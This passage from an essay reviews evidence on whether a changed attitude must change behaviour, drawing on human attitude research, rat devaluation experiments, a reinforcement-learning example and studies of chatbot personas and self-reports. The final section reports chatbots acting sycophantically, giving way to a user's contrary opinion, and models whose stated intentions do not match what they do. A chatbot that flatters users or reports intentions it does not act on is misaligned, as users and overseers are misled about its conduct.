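Later work has given Campbell's explanation less support. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004) asked people whether they would give money to a scholarship fund, first as a hypothetical question and then with real payments. On Campbell's view, people who agreed only in the hypothetical case should have had lukewarm attitudes toward giving, but their attitudes were no less favourable than those of the people who paid. Sheeran found a similar result for physical exercise when he reanalysed an earlier study. Campbell's explanation may still be right about the hotels, but it does not cover every case of saying one thing and doing another.

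Florian Kaiser and his colleagues developed Campbell's idea into a mathematical model, which they have applied mainly to protecting the environment. Each person has an attitude of a certain strength, and each act has a cost, which includes money, effort, inconvenience and social disapproval. In Campbell's strict version, a person performs an act only when her attitude outweighs its cost. Kaiser's version gives a probability instead. If p is the probability that she performs the act, then

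ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude − cost

where ln is the natural logarithm. When attitude and cost are equal, p is one half. Suppose that turning off the lights has a cost of 0, choosing a vegetarian lunch a cost of 3 and selling the car a cost of 7. If a woman's concern for the environment rises from 3 to 4, her chances of doing each change as follows.

| Act | Cost | Chance when attitude is 3 | Chance when attitude is 4 |
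|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off the lights | 0 | 95% | 98% |
| Vegetarian lunch | 3 | 50% | 73% |
| Selling the car | 7 | 2% | 5% |

The new attitude makes a large difference at lunch and very little elsewhere, because she already turned off the lights almost every time and will almost certainly keep the car. Someone who watched only the lights or the car could easily conclude that nothing about her had changed.

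The two versions of the model have different implications for the necessity claim. In Campbell's version, a rise in her attitude from 4 to 6 would change none of the three acts, because it would not take her past any of the costs. She would be like the vase owner whose liking for the vase fell, but not as far as the price on offer. In Kaiser's version, any change in attitude changes the probability of every act, as it does for the noisy chooser.

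In Kaiser's equation, lowering the cost of an act by 1 has the same effect as strengthening the attitude by 1. If a canteen makes its vegetarian lunches cheaper, more people will buy them even if nobody cares more about the environment. An increase in sales therefore cannot by itself show that anyone's attitude has changed.

The model may look circular, because it can measure a person's attitude by the demanding things she does for its sake and then use the attitude to explain those same things. Kaiser and his colleagues reply that researchers can estimate the attitude from a questionnaire and test it against something else, such as what a person actually picks for lunch or how much electricity she uses in a year. This removes the circularity, but Ajzen and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the model measures an attitude, a value, an intention or a general tendency to behave in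 a certain way. They find Kaiser's results on environmental behaviour encouraging, but want to see tests in other areas.

### Experiments that change people's minds

To find out what happens when an attitude changes, an experimenter has to change it in some people and compare them with others. In 2006, Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. Ajzen and colleagues report that intentions changed by an average of 0.66 of a standard deviation, and behaviour by 0.36. If both are normally distributed, the average person in the treated groups scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.

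So behaviour did change when intentions changed, but only about half as much. In Ajzen and Fishbein's theory, attitudes affect behaviour through intentions, which also depend on other things. One would therefore expect a change in attitude alone to affect behaviour less than an equal change in intention would.

We cannot tell from an average of 0.36 how many people failed to change. Everyone might have done slightly more, or some might have done a lot more while others did nothing. Studies of health behaviour suggest that the second is common. Ajzen and colleagues cite Sheeran's finding that between 26% and 57% of people who intended to use condoms, have a cancer screening or exercise did not do so. People who did not intend to do these things hardly ever did them, since it is much harder to have a cancer screening without meaning to than to miss one you intended to have.

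Some of these people had probably changed their minds before the time came to act. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow asked students twice, five weeks apart, whether they meant to study over the winter vacation. The correlation between intention and days of study was 0.58 for students whose intentions had stayed fairly stable and 0.08 for the others. A student who gave up her plan before the vacation and then didn't study is not a counterexample to the necessity claim, because she did what she had most recently decided to do.

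Others lacked control over their behaviour. Smokers in one study felt they had relatively little control over not smoking, and differences in how much control they felt accounted for 12% of the variation in their smoking, beyond what their intentions explained. For people attending an exercise class, who felt more in control, the corresponding figure was only 1%. A smoker who has come to hate cigarettes may keep smoking because she is addicted. Her case resembles that of the woman whose door is blocked by snow, except that the smoker's obstacle is internal.

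Others forget to do what they intended. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer found that people are much more likely to carry out an intention if they decide when, where and how, for example by choosing a time and place to take a daily vitamin pill. Across 94 samples, such planning improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 of a standard deviation. It may work by helping them remember, or by making them feel committed. In an experiment on returning a short survey, Ajzen, Czasch and Flood found that an explicit promise to return it worked as well as a plan, and that adding a plan to the promise made no difference.

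People can make such plans without valuing vitamins any more than before. If one of them simply decided to keep the bottle next to the kettle and then started taking the pills every day, an observer might well infer, wrongly, that she had come to care more about her health.

### Changing implicit attitudes

People sometimes hide their prejudice or do not know they have it, so psychologists have tried to measure it without asking. In the best-known method, the Implicit Association Test, a person presses keys to sort names or pictures along with words that are clearly good or bad. If she is quicker when one group's faces share a key with the good words, researchers take this to show that she associates that group with good things.

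In 2019, Forscher and colleagues combined the results of many attempts to change people's scores on implicit measures of attitude. The scores changed, but there was no overall effect on behaviour. Dai and Albarracin, in *It's Time to Do More Research on the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, cite this as further evidence that current implicit measures are only weakly related to what people do. Four large reviews had found average correlations with behaviour of 0.10 to 0.28 for implicit measures, compared with 0.24 to 0.54 for attitudes that people report openly.

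Experimenters changed something evaluative in a great many people, who on average went on behaving as before. This seems to be the best evidence so far against the causal reading, but what changed may not have been an attitude. Dai and Albarracin argue that the tests measure whatever knowledge comes to mind at that moment, much of it absorbed from the surrounding culture, and that this differs from a person's overall evaluation of a group. Someone may think of a group as aggressive, loud and musical, and her attitude depends on how she weighs these traits together. If training only makes one association come to mind more slowly for an afternoon, it is not surprising that she treats her colleagues as she always has.

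Two of the four reviews counted intentions and judgements, not only actions, as "behavioral outcomes". Dai and Albarracin examined eleven reports from one of these reviews and found that only five had measured overt acts. The correlations in these five ranged from 0.17 to 0.71, with the highest for attitudes toward alcoholic drinks. Dai and Albarracin suggest that people choose a beer largely by its taste and temperature, whereas hiring someone involves many other considerations. They recommend that implicit tests name a specific act in a specific setting, such as refusing to help a homeless Black person, instead of a whole group of people. Fishbein and Ajzen proposed the same remedy for ordinary questionnaires.

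### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Ethics classes are a natural place to look for changed values because they give students arguments about how to live. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only a handful of studies that had measured what students did afterwards. Two tested honesty in laboratories, and two looked at donations to student charities. Together, the studies suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect on behaviour, but he thought there were too few to support much of a conclusion.

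There were other reasons to expect little effect from teaching. Jonathan Haidt had argued that moral reasoning seldom drives moral judgement, and Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had studied how ethics professors behave. A conference poster by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) cites this work as a sign that philosophical argument about ethics might have little influence on everyday behaviour. But studies of professors, like Wicker's correlations, compare different people. If ethicists behave no better than their colleagues, it could be because studying ethics changes nobody's behaviour, or because people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to the subject and improve by studying it.

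An experiment on students can avoid this problem. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article on its topic, which for the meat group was a defence of vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. The students could also watch a related video. They then discussed the topic for 50 minutes in small groups led by teaching assistants.

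The students filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers tracked what they bought to eat on campus. Tracking purchases was better than asking students what they ate, since a student who has just spent an hour discussing factory farms can guess what answer her teacher might want. The researchers used the charity group as a comparison because a change in the canteen's menu, or a tendency to eat less meat late in the term, would have reduced meat purchases in both groups.

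The meat group's purchases of meat fell from 52% to 45% of what these students spent on their meal plans, according to preliminary results reported in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. The purchases showed no sign of returning to their old level in the two months for which the researchers had data. But the effect of Thurstone's film on schoolchildren took months to fade, so two months may be too short to tell whether the change would last.

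A drop from 52% to 45% means that spending on meat fell by about 13%. If the students all spent similar amounts, the average would be the same whether they each cut back by roughly an eighth or about one in eight meat eaters gave up meat and the rest ate as much as before. The figures also cover only the meal plan, so a student who skipped the chicken at lunch could have eaten a burger in town that evening.

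The result shows that an hour or two of ordinary teaching can change what people buy. It does not show that a changed attitude must do so, or even that a changed attitude was responsible in every case. According to *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, it is unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. Rachels's argument may have persuaded some students that eating meat is wrong. The video may have put others off the taste, changing their attitude to meat as a food but not to the ethics of eating it. Still others may have agreed with Rachels all along and only needed reminding, in which case their behaviour changed without a change of attitude.

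The same researchers followed this up in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, whose title gives the main result. This time, all 730 students, from three large classes, read Rachels and discussed him for 50 minutes. Half of them also watched a film that argued for vegetarianism and included footage of factory farms. Because every student did the reading and discussion, comparing the two halves tests the effect of the film better than the effect of the reading and discussion. The paper also mentions an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, published in 2020, in which students likewise bought less meat after seeing material on the subject.

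Schwitzgebel had a practical reason for asking whether ethics teaching affects what students do. If it never did, he said in a UC Riverside news release (2020), their teachers might need different aims. A single positive result is enough to refute the idea that it never does. The claim that a changed attitude must change behaviour is just as general, and a single student could refute it in its strict causal form. She would have to start the class thinking it was fine to buy factory-farmed meat, finish it believing that this was wrong, and still buy as much of it as she did in the previous month. Group averages cannot identify such a student, so a researcher would have to match each student's change of opinion with her own receipts.

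If there was such a student, whether she made a mistake would depend on her reasons, which her receipts would not show. She might believe that the canteen orders the same amount of chicken whatever she does, so skipping it would not spare any birds. She could then disapprove of the whole industry and still see no point in changing her lunch. Or she might think that she ought to stop, but buy the chicken each day because she was hungry and it smelled good.

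## Rats that keep working for a food they have learned to reject

The student in the canteen may also buy the chicken out of habit. If she has gone to the same counter every day for a year, the plate may be on her tray before she has thought about factory farms. Her receipts would not show this either. Psychologists have developed a way to separate habit from other explanations. They developed it with rats because an experimenter can control almost everything a laboratory rat learns about a food.

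In this research, an action is a habit if a familiar situation triggers it directly, whatever the agent now thinks of the result. An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the agent expects to get from it and how much the agent wants that.

Two early learning theorists, Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman, disagreed about why a trained rat presses a lever that delivers food. Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. A rat that gets food after pressing the lever becomes more likely to press when it next sees the lever, but it does not press in order to get food. Tolman held that the rat learns that pressing brings food, and presses because it wants the food. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that if the rat stops wanting the food, Tolman's theory predicts that it will press less, while Thorndike's predicts that it will press as before.

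### The devaluation experiment

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested these predictions at Cambridge in 1981. Their experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, had three steps.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food, which arrived whatever they did.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until the rats had an aversion to it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
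3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came. The experimenters counted the presses.

The second step is devaluation, making an outcome unattractive to an animal after it has learned to work for it. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Illness in general cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Nor can a learned link between pressing and illness, because no rat had felt sick after pressing the lever. As Tolman's account predicts, the rats seem to have combined two things they learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

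The third step has to take place without food. If pressing still brought the devalued food, each press would have an unpleasant result, and even Thorndike's rat would soon press less. Without food, a rat can only use what it learned before the test. But all the rats gradually stop pressing, since they get nothing for it, so the experimenters have to compare rats that have an aversion to the food with rats that still like it.

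The rats in the 1981 experiments had earned 100 rewards each. In 1982 Adams compared rats that earned 100 rewards with rats that earned 500, at one reward per press. Nelson (2006) describes the procedure in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. Half the rats in each group then ate the food and received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other half received harmless injections without eating the food first. Adams tested all the rats without food, and later with food.

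| Rewards earned in training | Pressing without food, compared with rats that still liked it | Pressing once food returned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Significantly lower | Lower |
| 500 | About the same | Lower |

The rats with the longer training went on working for a food they had learned to reject. The last column shows that the illness had put them off the food, so a failure to learn the aversion can't explain why they kept working. A more recent experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, found the same pattern and also measured how much the rats ate. After the lithium injections, they ate far fewer sucrose pellets than the comparison rats but pressed about as often when no pellets came. They pressed less only once pellets were available again.

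The rats' refusal to eat the pellets is evidence, independent of their lever pressing, that their attitude has changed. But the refusal is also behaviour toward the pellets, so the experiment cannot refute the claim that a changed attitude must change *some* behaviour toward its object. It does count against the stronger claim that a changed attitude must change behaviour on every relevant occasion.

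A defender might reply that pressing the lever is behaviour toward the pellets only if the rat knows that the lever brings them, and that after 500 rewards the rat may no longer know this. Work on the rat's brain suggests that it still knows. In 2003 Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, in rats with long training, and the rats' pressing became sensitive to the value of the food again. Nelson concludes that long training leaves a rat's knowledge of what the lever brings intact but suppresses its influence on what the rat does.

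### What turns an action into a habit

Adams found that repetition alone was not enough to make rats keep pressing after devaluation. He trained other rats on a schedule that gave food for about one press in nine or ten, so that they pressed roughly as often as the rats with 500 rewards but earned only 100. The rats still pressed less after devaluation when this training took two days, but not when he spread it over ten.

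In another experiment, one group of rats earned 50 rewards, spent nine sessions receiving free food with the lever withdrawn, and then earned another 50. These rats also pressed regardless of the food's value, but rats that earned the same 100 rewards without the free food did not. Getting used to the food seems to matter as well as getting used to the lever.

The reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more of it. On an interval schedule, food is available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that even short training on an interval schedule produced pressing that did not depend on the food's value, while similar training on a ratio schedule did not. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control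 with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that the influence of the food's value appeared to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol on a ratio schedule in at least 100 sessions. They still pressed less if they had just had some alcohol, although the way this sensitivity changed over time varied between rats.

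Rats that can perform more than one action for more than one reward also tend to stay goal-directed. Colwill and Rescorla reported this in 1985, and in a later study they found that longer training made rats *more* sensitive to devaluation. Long training can therefore lead a rat to keep working for a food it no longer wants, but only under some conditions.

### Stored and planned values

Both results make sense if a rat can work out the value of pressing in two ways, which Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call caching and tree search in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. In caching, the rat uses a single stored number for how well an act has turned out. In tree search, it looks ahead through the steps that would follow the act and considers what they would lead to now.

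A simple rule for updating a stored value Q after each press is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward the press brought and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The rule moves Q part of the way toward the latest reward. A planned value is

chance that pressing brings food × what the food is worth now

Suppose the food was worth 1 during training and every press produced it, so the planned and stored values are both 1. The rat then becomes ill after eating the food, which is now worth 0 to it. The planned value falls to 1 × 0 = 0 before the rat touches the lever again. The stored value is still 1, because the rule updates it only after a press, and it includes no record of which food it came from.

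In the test, pressing brings no food, so r = 0. With α = 0.1, the first press lowers Q to 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9, the second lowers it to 0.81, and after ten presses Q is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The planned value also falls for a rat that still likes the food, because the rat learns that pressing no longer brings food. If its estimate of the chance of food falls at the same rate as Q, the values compare as follows.

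| | Before the first press of the test | After ten presses without food |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value, food still liked | 1 | 0.35 |
| Stored value, food devalued | 1 | 0.35 |
| Planned value, food still liked | 1 | 0.35 |
| Planned value, food devalued | 0 | 0 |

Rats that use stored values should therefore behave the same whether or not they have an aversion to the food, while rats that use planned values should behave differently from the start of the test if they have one. A rat slowing down during the test doesn't show which kind of value it uses, because three of the four values fall.

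The example also shows why giving the rats food during the test would mislead. Suppose getting the disgusting food counts as a reward of −1. The first press then lowers the stored value to 1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8, and after ten presses the value is about −0.30. For a rat that still likes the food, the value stays at 1. The two rats would soon behave differently even though neither was planning.

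Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain computes both values and uses whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about the lever or the food immediately changes the value of every act that leads to it. But looking several steps ahead introduces errors that remain however long the training. A stored value needs more experience to become accurate but almost no calculation to use. In their simulations, planning therefore controlled lever pressing early in training, and stored values controlled it later. With two acts and two foods, the simulated rat had less experience of each, and planning stayed in control.

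To get the food, a rat has to press the lever and then put its head into the food tray. In one experiment, rats with long training still visited the tray less after devaluation, although the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups. This theory also makes sense of that result, because planning should be more reliable for the tray, which is one step from the food, than for the lever, which is two. A rat might then press the lever as before but be less inclined to check the tray for food.

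Such a rat may not be making a mistake. Pressing takes effort and can bring only food the rat rejects, so it does the rat no good. But Daw and colleagues regard both ways of computing value as serving the same ends. Relying on stored values for well-practised acts may be a good policy even if it sometimes produces a pointless act, just as it may be reasonable not to reconsider one's resolutions. This case still doesn't refute the rational reading of the necessity claim if that reading concerns single acts, because an agent that took everything it knew into account would stop pressing.

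The same distinction applies to artificial agents. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, stores a value for each act in each state, and Daw and colleagues used a version of it to model caching. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned stored values of 1 for fetching a blue box and 0.5 for fetching a red one. Its designers then change the reward function so that blue boxes earn nothing. If the robot always takes the act with the higher value and has a learning rate of 0.1, it will fetch seven more blue boxes, bringing the value of fetching one down to 0.48, and then switch to red. If it stopped learning when training ended, it will fetch blue boxes indefinitely. A robot that planned with the new reward function would switch immediately.

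Many systems combine the two methods by looking a few steps ahead and using stored values for later steps. Such a system can respond at once to a changed reward three steps away, but not to the same change ten steps away.

It is less clear that the robot's attitude has changed than that the rat's has, since the rat refuses the pellets when they are in front of it. If the robot contains only its stored values, the new reward function changes how its designers will score it, but not how much it values blue boxes. To be a counterexample like the rat, the robot would need some other part that represents blue boxes as worthless without affecting what it fetches.

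### The trouble with showing it in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the rats' pattern in human adults. Volunteers pressed buttons for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. Those who had trained for three days pressed for both snacks much as before.

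Other researchers have had great difficulty repeating this result. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people's behaviour more habitual. Two were attempts to replicate the original result, and some of the others used tasks in which people have to withhold a practised response once its outcome has lost its value. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) combined work from several laboratories and again found no overall effect of longer training.

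A different test has done no better with people. Experimenters leave the reward attractive but make responding prevent it, so anyone who wants the reward should stop responding. The test works in rats. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, a sugar solution arrived by itself at random times, but pressing one of two levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever cut back on pressing the lever that delayed the sugar, while rats that had earned 360 did not. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried a test of this kind with people and gave the result in their title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

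Perhaps the training in these studies was too short. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that a measurable effect may require weeks or months of repetition. More repetition did not make people respond more habitually in that study either, but it did make their responses feel more automatic. People who reported this made more slips, responding for something that was no longer worth having. People who know they are in an experiment may also think more about each press than they would about flipping a light switch at home.

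Even with very little practice at earning a reward, young children can keep working for it after they have tired of it. In *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) taught 42 three- and four-year-olds to touch two butterfly pictures on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. The experimenters then showed the children three clips from one of the cartoons, five times each, to make them tired of it. In a final minute, when touching the butterflies no longer played clips, children who had trained with both butterflies on the screen preferred the one for the fresher cartoon. Children who had seen only one butterfly at a time had no preference. Both groups had earned only about ten clips of each kind, so long practice cannot explain the difference. Klossek and colleagues attribute it to the experience of choosing between two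 outcomes.

In studies that appear to find human habits, people may keep responding because the devaluation was too weak and they still want the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A volunteer who says she is full after a bowl of crisps may still want a few more, and if she keeps pressing the button for them, her behaviour matches her attitude.

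The human experiments therefore give much weaker support than the rat experiments to the idea that long training makes behaviour independent of attitude. People do have habits, and someone who has moved a clock from the kitchen wall may look for it there for weeks. But researchers have not reliably produced in people the change that Adams found in rats, whose behaviour, after long training, stopped depending on the value of its outcome.

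### Liking without wanting

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that an animal's attitude to a food has at least two parts, which they call "liking" and "wanting". "Liking" is the pleasure the animal gets from tasting the food, and "wanting" is how strongly a reward, or a sign of one, attracts the animal. The quotation marks indicate that neither process has to be conscious.

Berridge and Robinson's evidence includes an experiment in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), in which they destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many researchers had thought produced pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. If dopamine produced pleasure, they should also have stopped liking sugar. But when the experimenters put a sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips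 as healthy rats do, and they gaped as usual at bitter quinine. These reactions suggest that the rats still liked sugar, even though they did nothing to get it.

The rats could also acquire new dislikes. After the experimenters paired a sweet taste with illness, the rats reacted to it with signs of disgust. This is an unusually clear case of a changed attitude with no change in what an animal sets out to do, because the rats did not seek food before or after the change. But their facial reactions changed, and anyone who counts those as behaviour would not regard the rats as a counterexample. The rats are the reverse of Putnam's super-spartans, who suppressed every involuntary sign of feeling but could still choose what to do.

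"Wanting" can also continue without "liking". *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* explains that on Berridge and Robinson's theory, "wanting" often accompanies pleasure but does not itself involve any feeling. This would explain how a smoker could stop enjoying cigarettes and still feel drawn to them. She counts against the necessity claim if the attitude in question is liking, which has changed without changing what she does, but not if it is "wanting", which has not changed.

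### A cue that became attractive overnight

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge described rats that changed their response to a signal for salt before they had tasted the salt again. Whenever one lever slid into the cage, an extremely salty solution ran into the rats' mouths. A second lever signalled sugar. The rats did not have to press either lever. They approached the sugar lever and soon learned to back away from the salt lever.

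The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were dangerously short of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it eagerly before any salt had come. They had never tasted salt in a state that made it pleasant.

A stored value that changes only with experience cannot explain this. Every earlier encounter with the lever had ended badly, so its stored value should have stayed low until the lever brought something good. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces Berridge's preferred explanation to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that the pull of a cue depends on both what the animal has learned about it and the present state of its body. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* turns this idea into a mathematical model and describes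 earlier experiments with similar results, in which rats had tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. Once they were short of salt, they drank the bitter or sour liquid even when it contained no salt.

Dopamine's role is less certain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region many researchers associate with motivation, did not reduce rats' appetite for salt but did affect how much water they drank. Different kinds of "wanting" may depend on different mechanisms.

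Hunger and a shortage of salt seem to affect behaviour differently. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then fed them more before a test in which the lever gave no food. The rats pressed about as much as before, unless they had already eaten the pellets when they were not very hungry. By contrast, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* reports that rats short of salt for the first time will work harder for it without having tasted it in that state. Rats may have a specialised appetite for salt that does not depend on such experience.

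The well-fed rats may keep pressing the lever because their attitude to the pellets has not yet changed, in which case they are not another example of behaviour that fails to follow a changed attitude. On the usual explanation, a rat has to eat pellets when it is nearly full to discover that they are worth less to it then. Until it does, it presses for them because it still rates them highly, even though it is less hungry. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the rat can already work out the pellets' lower value but is too unsure of the answer to act on it, so the value stored by its caching system controls its pressing. If they are right, a rat whose caching system no longer worked would press less as soon as it was less hungry, without having to taste the pellets first.

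## Language models given new attitudes by prompt or by training

The rats' refusal to eat showed that their attitude to the pellets had changed, whatever they did at the lever. Language models offer no such separate sign, because almost everything they do is produce text. A language model is a program that continues a text, one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. If someone asks a chatbot what it likes or what its character is like, it will usually answer, and an experimenter can easily change that answer. It is much harder to find out whether anything else has changed with it.

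Experimenters give language models new attitudes by prompting or by fine-tuning. In prompting, they add a persona to the prompt, the text a model starts from, for example by describing the model as warm and considerate. The model itself stays the same, so the effect disappears in a new conversation without the description. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen texts or reward it for certain kinds of answer. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the effect carries over into later conversations.

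### Personas in the prompt

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether personas change what chatbots do as well as what they say about themselves. Their twelve chatbots ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to a 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each chatbot answered two psychological questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control and the pursuit of goals.

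Before adding any special persona, the researchers checked whether the answers predicted behaviour in five tests. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a test were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that psychologists have found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. One large model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better, at 82%.

The researchers then gave the chatbots an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. A chatbot answered a moral dilemma that had no objectively correct answer, then received the same dilemma along with a user's contrary opinion. The researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. In a second experiment, they gave the chatbots a persona with strong self-regulation and measured risk-taking with the Columbia Card Task. In this task, a player decides how many of 32 cards to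 turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. In people, agreeableness is associated with conformity, and self-regulation with taking fewer risks.

The researchers used a chatbot's scores to infer whether it had been using the persona. They tried three ways of writing each persona.

| Persona | Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
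| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulating | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulating | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

Each additional standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds that the chatbot had the persona by e^coefficient. A typical coefficient for self-reported agreeableness is 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52, while the one for sycophancy is 0.03, which multiplies them by 1.03. It was therefore easy to tell from the questionnaire which chatbots had the agreeable persona, but very hard to tell from the dilemmas.

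These coefficients measure how reliably the persona can be identified from a score, not how many points the score moved. They also combine all twelve chatbots, so if the persona made some more sycophantic and others less, these effects could cancel out. The coefficient of 0.32 was statistically significant, so one way of writing the agreeable persona did make the chatbots somewhat more sycophantic.

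The persona probably did not change an attitude. The prompt described an agreeable character and the questionnaire measured agreeableness, so a chatbot could answer by restating its prompt. An actor could fill in the same questionnaire as a character he had just read about, and his answers would not show that his own attitudes had changed. But an actor would also try to play the card game in character. The chatbots mostly did not do this, so role-play does not fully explain the result.

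The tests were also unlikely to show the effects of a changed attitude. A considerate person has no special reason to change her mind about a moral dilemma because a stranger disagrees. The tests compared a broad trait, agreeableness, with a specific act, giving way on a particular dilemma. Fishbein and Ajzen had blamed the same kind of mismatch for the weak correlations between attitudes and behaviour in early research on people.

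### Asking about the act itself

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a largely overlapping team, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), tested how much of the earlier result was due to this mismatch. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which grew out of Fishbein and Ajzen's work. For example, the researchers asked a model whether it intended to flip cards carefully in this particular game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious. They also varied whether they put the questions in the same conversation as the test or in a separate one, where the model has no record of what it said.

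They tested eleven models on the card game, the moral dilemmas and two other tasks. In the honesty task, a model answers factual questions and states its confidence twice. The implicit bias task adapts the Implicit Association Test to test for stereotyped pairings of words and social groups. The middle columns of the table give the correlation between what the models said and what they did. The last column compares their behaviour with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

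| Task | Words and acts, same conversation | Words and acts, separate conversations | Acts with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, about what researchers find between people's intentions and their behaviour. Even then, the Big Five questions predicted almost nothing on these tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07.

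For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared when the questions moved to a separate conversation. The models' answers stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed. Each version of the questionnaire described a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about without being told to, so the questionnaire partly caused the behaviour it was supposed to predict. People may also do something because they have said they will, but they remember saying it, while a language model without added memory carries nothing over to the next conversation.

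The correlations for implicit bias were negative. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, its pairings tended to be more stereotyped. This also happened when the questionnaire and the pairings were in separate conversations, so answering the questionnaire did not cause it. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a model's training produces both the good intentions and the stereotypes.

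The averages don't show how much the models differed. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The researchers also gave the models 30 different personas. These made self-reports more consistent from one conversation to another in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But no model gained a positive correlation across conversations if it had lacked one before, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

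The 2026 paper therefore revises the claim that self-reports do not predict what a model will do. They can predict some acts if the questions are specific enough, though often only while the answers are still part of the conversation. The paper supports the earlier finding that personas change what models say about themselves far more reliably than what they do. That finding is now harder to explain away, because the models described their intentions about the same act the researchers measured.

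### Comparing models instead of changing them

Other studies, which did not try to change any attitude, have also found a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire built around the ways language models behave, and it did not predict their behaviour either.

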